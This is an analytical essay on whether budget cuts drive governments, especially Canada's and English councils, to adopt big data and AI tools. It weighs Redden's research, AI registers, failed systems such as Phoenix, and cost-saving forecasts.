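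Redden's 2015 chapter draws on 16 interviews and written responses that she gathered in 2013 and 2014. She approached 18 federal departments and three agencies, and six of the 21 agreed to take part. Two of the six answered only in writing, so she spoke to four federal officials. She also interviewed five provincial public servants and five consultants who worked with the federal government.

One of the consultants said that tight budgets in areas such as health were leading public servants to use more data analysis, because they wanted programmes to be more effective and efficient. Consultants see why their clients buy their services, but they may also have an interest in promoting them. Redden notes that many IT companies were marketing big data analysis as a way to save money.

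Human Resources and Skills Development Canada, then the federal employment department, is a better example because it stated its motive. It was developing predictive analytics to save money by reducing errors and fraud in Employment Insurance, which supports people who lose their jobs. Software would search several databases for people who had received too much, and staff would investigate the flagged files. The plan shows that the department wanted to save money, but not that budget cuts caused the plan, because a department with a healthy budget would also want to stop overpayments.

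However, a public servant told Redden that "fiscal restraint" had stopped budgets for IT and programmes from growing. A new system needed software, computing power and a skilled team, so she had to ask herself "what will I stop doing if instead I want to work on this". Another public servant said that tighter central control of spending made it hard to do anything new in IT. Redden also heard that some government bodies charged each other for information, and that IT staff had to bill other departments for time spent in meetings. Redden lists cost as a barrier to using big data.

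The official who complained of budget restraint still expected the government to use more big data over the next five years, to become more productive and efficient. By her account, tight budgets made data analysis more attractive but also delayed it. She also said the government had created Shared Services Canada to merge basic IT systems, and hoped this would free up resources for analysis.

The government's most advanced users of big data do not fit well with the argument that tight budgets drive automation. Interviewees agreed that the intelligence agencies were far ahead of other departments. Among the rest, some of the biggest users were the departments for natural resources, the environment and agriculture. Their sensors produced large amounts of data, so they had plenty to analyse whether or not their budgets were shrinking.

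For *Democratic governance in an age of datafication* (2018), Redden used freedom of information requests as well as interviews to try to get past the problem of access. She adapted counter-mapping, a method from critical cartography, to chart what the Canadian government was doing with big data and what officials said internally about the risks. She found more concerns and risks than people often discussed in public, along with "significant areas of silence". She concludes that public institutions must change to protect citizens' rights and give people a way to intervene, a conclusion that doesn't depend on why departments adopted the systems.

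### The census and other lost evidence

Redden also points out in her 2015 chapter that Canada's Conservative government was adopting big data while it cut other sources of information, including the mandatory long-form census and the National Council of Welfare, which advised the government on poverty. Officials had used the census to justify spending on social programmes and to direct the money to where people needed it. Redden argues that its loss made poor people easier to ignore.

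Social media could not fill the gap, because people with more money and education were more likely to leave data there. If poor people make up a fifth of a city's residents but write only a twentieth of the online posts about its buses, an analyst who counts posts will give their complaints a quarter of the weight they deserve. Redden connects this to "strategic ignorance", the idea that a government can benefit from not knowing about a problem, because that knowledge would give people a reason to demand action.

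A voluntary survey replaced Canada's mandatory long-form census in 2011. *When Data Are Compromised by Politics* (2015), a snurb.info blog post about a talk Redden gave that year, reports her warning that cuts had left few other sources of evidence. The Liberal government elected in October 2015 restored one of the most important sources, the mandatory long form, for the 2016 census. The government still went on adopting data tools, so it did not need to lose the census in order to use them.

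The census is also a poor example of austerity. Ministers defended the change mainly as protection from intrusive questions, not as a way to save money. The change is evidence of which facts a government wants to collect, and a government with money to spare could have the same preferences.

### Two registers of government tools

Redden later led a project to list the automated tools that Canadian public bodies use. She and four colleagues at the Starling Centre, a research centre on technology and society, launched the Tracking Automated Governance register in April 2024, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024). The register listed 303 tools, 95 percent of them used by federal agencies. Redden spent two years compiling it from news reports, parliamentary documents and access-to-information requests.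 The government's own register of impact assessments had only 18 entries at the time, partly because it covered only systems that directly affect people or businesses.

The tools described in CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* include software for sorting visa applications, predicting how a court would rule in a tax case and flagging unusual bankruptcy filings. Fisheries officials used AI to spot marine mammals in aerial images, and the defence department tried using it to reduce bias in hiring. Some of these tools could replace staff time, but others did work that the government might never have paid people to do.

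Redden said that the available information often did not show when or why an agency had introduced a system. We therefore can't use the register to work out what share of the tools agencies adopted to save money. The register does include a Public Health Agency of Canada project that analysed social media for warning signs of suicide. The agency gave cost and "methodologies" among its reasons for stopping the project.

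The federal government published its own AI register in November 2025, covering more than 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. Many entries listed aims such as "reducing workload" and "managing backlogs". One system at the employment department, for example, finds Employment Insurance cases that a recalculation would not change, which could spare staff unnecessary work.

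Das and colleagues interpret these aims as a response to staff shortages, burdensome procedures and chronic work pressure. That reading is sensible and gives Redden's argument some support. But a backlog can also grow without budget cuts, when more people apply or a new law adds a step.

The dates also complicate the argument. Das and colleagues found that the development and use of AI systems had increased since 2022, but the federal public service kept growing until 2024, so much of the increase came before the present round of cuts. Tools that process or generate language were among the most common in the register, so better language models probably explain more of the growth than budget changes do.

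### Whether automation needs spare money

The opposing prediction is that agencies automate when they have spare money and staff, which management researchers call slack. Someone has to choose a system, prepare the data, train the users and fix faults while the old service keeps running. An agency with a severe staff shortage may therefore never automate, even if it badly wants to.

There is some evidence from Canada that automation depends on an agency's skills and budget. The federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies, but only 42 appear in the official register, and a smaller group runs most of the systems. That group includes Statistics Canada and the National Research Council, which have many technical staff. But their work also suits data analysis, so skills and budgets may not fully explain why they run so many systems.

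The evidence from England is stronger. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, Atkinson, Boroda and Gottesman (2025) write that 15 years of cuts have left councils severely short of resources, yet only 4 percent of council leaders say they use AI innovatively. Finance departments often demand a quick return on investment, so many projects never start or lose support before anyone can improve them. Councils also struggle to recruit people who can build or buy AI tools.

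The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) found similar problems across the public sector. Technology spending in 2023 was about £26 billion, roughly 30 percent less than comparable organisations spent. Digital and data specialists made up 2 percent of council staff, half the benchmark. In 2024, half of public sector recruitment campaigns for these jobs failed.

The 4 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that longer austerity always produces more automation. If cuts were enough to bring about automation, English councils should have been among the keenest users of AI by 2025. The figure may understate their use, since a council can use AI without its leader calling the use innovative. Dozens of councils had also been using simpler predictive systems years earlier.

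A fair test would separate the size of a cut from the amount of money left. For example, two agencies that do the same work might each have £80 million a year, but the first had £100 million five years ago and the second has always had £80 million. If cuts drive automation, the first should now adopt more automated systems than the second. If spare money matters most, the two should adopt about the same number, and both should adopt fewer than a similar agency with £120 million. Researchers can't run this test with the Canadian registers alone, because the registers list systems but not the budgets of the agencies that run them.

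### How a shortage changes what governments buy

Both predictions can be partly right. A shortage of money may make agencies more eager to automate but less able to do it well. In that case, poorer agencies would not necessarily adopt more systems, but they would tend to choose systems that cost little upfront, come from a supplier or attract outside funding. They would also spend less on testing.

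The UK review describes how this can happen. Ministers limit headcount to control spending, so departments find it easier to bring in contractors than to hire permanent staff. In central government, the average contractor costs three times as much per year as the average civil servant. A department that could have hired a developer for £60,000 may therefore spend £180,000 on a contractor, and lose that person's knowledge when the contract ends. Across the public sector, 55 percent of digital and data spending in 2023 went on contractors, consultants and managed services, and less than 20 percent on permanent staff.

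Funding rules have a similar effect. Many public bodies said they could get capital for a new system more easily than money to run one, although modern software depends on subscriptions and constant repair. Only 28 percent of the review's survey respondents thought their organisation could properly monitor and manage its suppliers. An organisation that cannot do this can buy a risk-scoring product without being able to tell whether it works.

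Tusikov and Haggart (2026), in *Mark Carney Thinks AI Will Save Money. It Will Also Cost Lives*, report that the Canadian government expected its Phoenix payroll system for public servants to save C$70 million a year. It has so far spent C$4.34 billion trying to fix the system, equal to 62 years of the promised savings. Canada's auditor general found in 2018 that the officials in charge had removed functions and cancelled a pilot to stay within their budget and schedule. Although Phoenix does not score families, it shows how pressure to save can lead officials to remove the checks that would have exposed a bad system.

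Some cases don't fit this explanation. Bristol built its own model partly to avoid high maintenance costs, and Michigan failed to test MiDAS despite a large budget. In the Canadian register, agencies had developed 43.3 percent of the systems themselves and outside vendors had developed 38.1 percent, so a preference for bought-in systems is not universal. The explanation could still hold for councils, because federal agencies are better placed than a small council to write software.

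### Canada's spending cuts and AI plans since 2025

Canada's recent budgets link cuts to automation more directly than anything in Redden's 2015 interviews. Tusikov and Haggart write that Prime Minister Mark Carney's government has made "deploying AI at scale" central to its effort to raise productivity and reduce costs. The plan would remove 28,000 jobs by 2029 and save C$60 billion over several years. In *Budget 2025*, the Canadian Union of Public Employees accused the government of planning to replace workers with AI without proper consultation.

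The government's language has been more positive. In September 2026 Carney launched Digital Transformation Canada, an organisation that will lead the use of AI across the public service. *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) gives the purpose as faster, more secure and more reliable services from a more productive country. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the budget of 5 November 2026 set aside C$1 billion over five years for technology projects. The same budget kept the public service "on track" to shrink by 10 percent by 2029.

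Macdonald (2026), in *Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts*, puts the cuts at C$54 billion over four years, an average of C$13.5 billion a year. The technology fund averages C$200 million a year, about 1.5 percent of the cuts. For AI to make up for much of the lost money, the government would have to get very large savings from modest spending. A week after the budget, Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, wrote that the government had given no further details of the projects.

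The cuts are also uneven. According to Global News' *To chop spending, Ottawa will cut science, tourism, foreign aid programs*, 85 departments will together spend C$31 billion less in 2026–27, while 40 others will spend C$23 billion more. That makes Canada a promising place to test Redden's argument. If she is right about adoption, AI systems should spread faster in the shrinking departments than in growing departments that do similar work.

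The budgets do not yet show whether the job cuts or the plans for AI came first. Ministers may have decided to cut jobs and then looked to AI to keep services running, as Redden's account of adoption would predict. Or they may have thought the cuts were acceptable because they expected AI to do the work. That would support her claim that these systems make cuts easier to justify, though in this case the promise of future software would have been enough to justify them.

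Tusikov and Haggart argue that the savings are unlikely to appear, because people have to check AI's work at every step. They cite a permanent residence application that Canada's immigration department rejected after an AI tool invented some of the applicant's job duties. The department says its tools do not reject applications or recommend rejection. But an official who relies on a false summary can still make the wrong decision, and staff with too many files have less time to notice the mistake.

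Tusikov and Haggart also describe Quebec's Project UNIR, a 2025 overhaul of social assistance that uses algorithms to help decide who is eligible. A single agent used to follow each person's case, but under the project officials in different regions each handled part of it. One man killed himself after staff wrongly told him that he was ineligible, and Tusikov and Haggart argue that the lack of an agent who knew his file made the error worse. Quebec has since spent millions on a private firm to answer the extra phone calls. Because the wrong information came from staff, the case is better evidence about the loss of a familiar caseworker than about the accuracy of an algorithm.

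### The case for automating when money is short

Some people agree that cuts have made councils want these tools, but think the councils are right to want them. Atkinson and colleagues argue that councils can't keep rationing services, spending their reserves and moving money between programmes. They estimate that English councils will need £16 billion more in 2029 than in 2020. Seven councils have gone bankrupt since 2018. Refusing a tool that saves staff time would also harm people who are already waiting for help. As of March 2024, more than 78,000 people in England had waited at least six months for a care assessment.

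The institute matched the work of one council's staff to a database of 19,000 tasks, which it had ranked by how much AI might affect them. It concluded that AI could automate or improve at least 26 percent of the council's tasks and save a million hours a year, worth about £30 million. Scaled up to England and Wales, the estimate came to 380 million hours and £8 billion. The UK government has claimed that fully digitising the whole public sector could bring more than £45 billion a year in savings and productivity benefits.

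These figures are mostly forecasts of what technology could do. The £8 billion is staff time valued at about £21 an hour, and a council saves that money only if it employs fewer people or avoids hiring more. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that councils could use the time to improve services, reduce pressure on staff or do more preventative work. Those may be better uses than job cuts, but they would not close a budget gap. Even if councils turned all of the time into cash savings, £8 billion would cover only half of the extra £16 billion.

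Faster work also does not provide the help that people are waiting for. Atkinson and colleagues estimate that AI could clear a backlog of 227,000 care assessments in one month. If the council then had no money to pay for the care, many of those people would wait for care instead of an assessment. Those who turned out not to need care would at least find out sooner, and the council would know how many people were going without the care they needed.

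Their paper is a proposal to government rather than a reply to Redden, but it suggests an objection to her argument. The institute mostly recommends tools for paperwork, enquiries and planning applications. A council could reject risk scores for families and still use AI to write up a social worker's notes. The harms Redden describes in child welfare would then be a reason for a poor council to choose its tools carefully rather than avoid automation.

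That distinction may be hard to maintain. Atkinson and colleagues also want an AI assistant to help residents find services and check their eligibility for benefits, and they suggest that councils could use the data it collects to "target interventions". A council that bought the assistant to answer questions would then hold new records of which residents were struggling, and a shortage of money would give it a reason to rank those residents.
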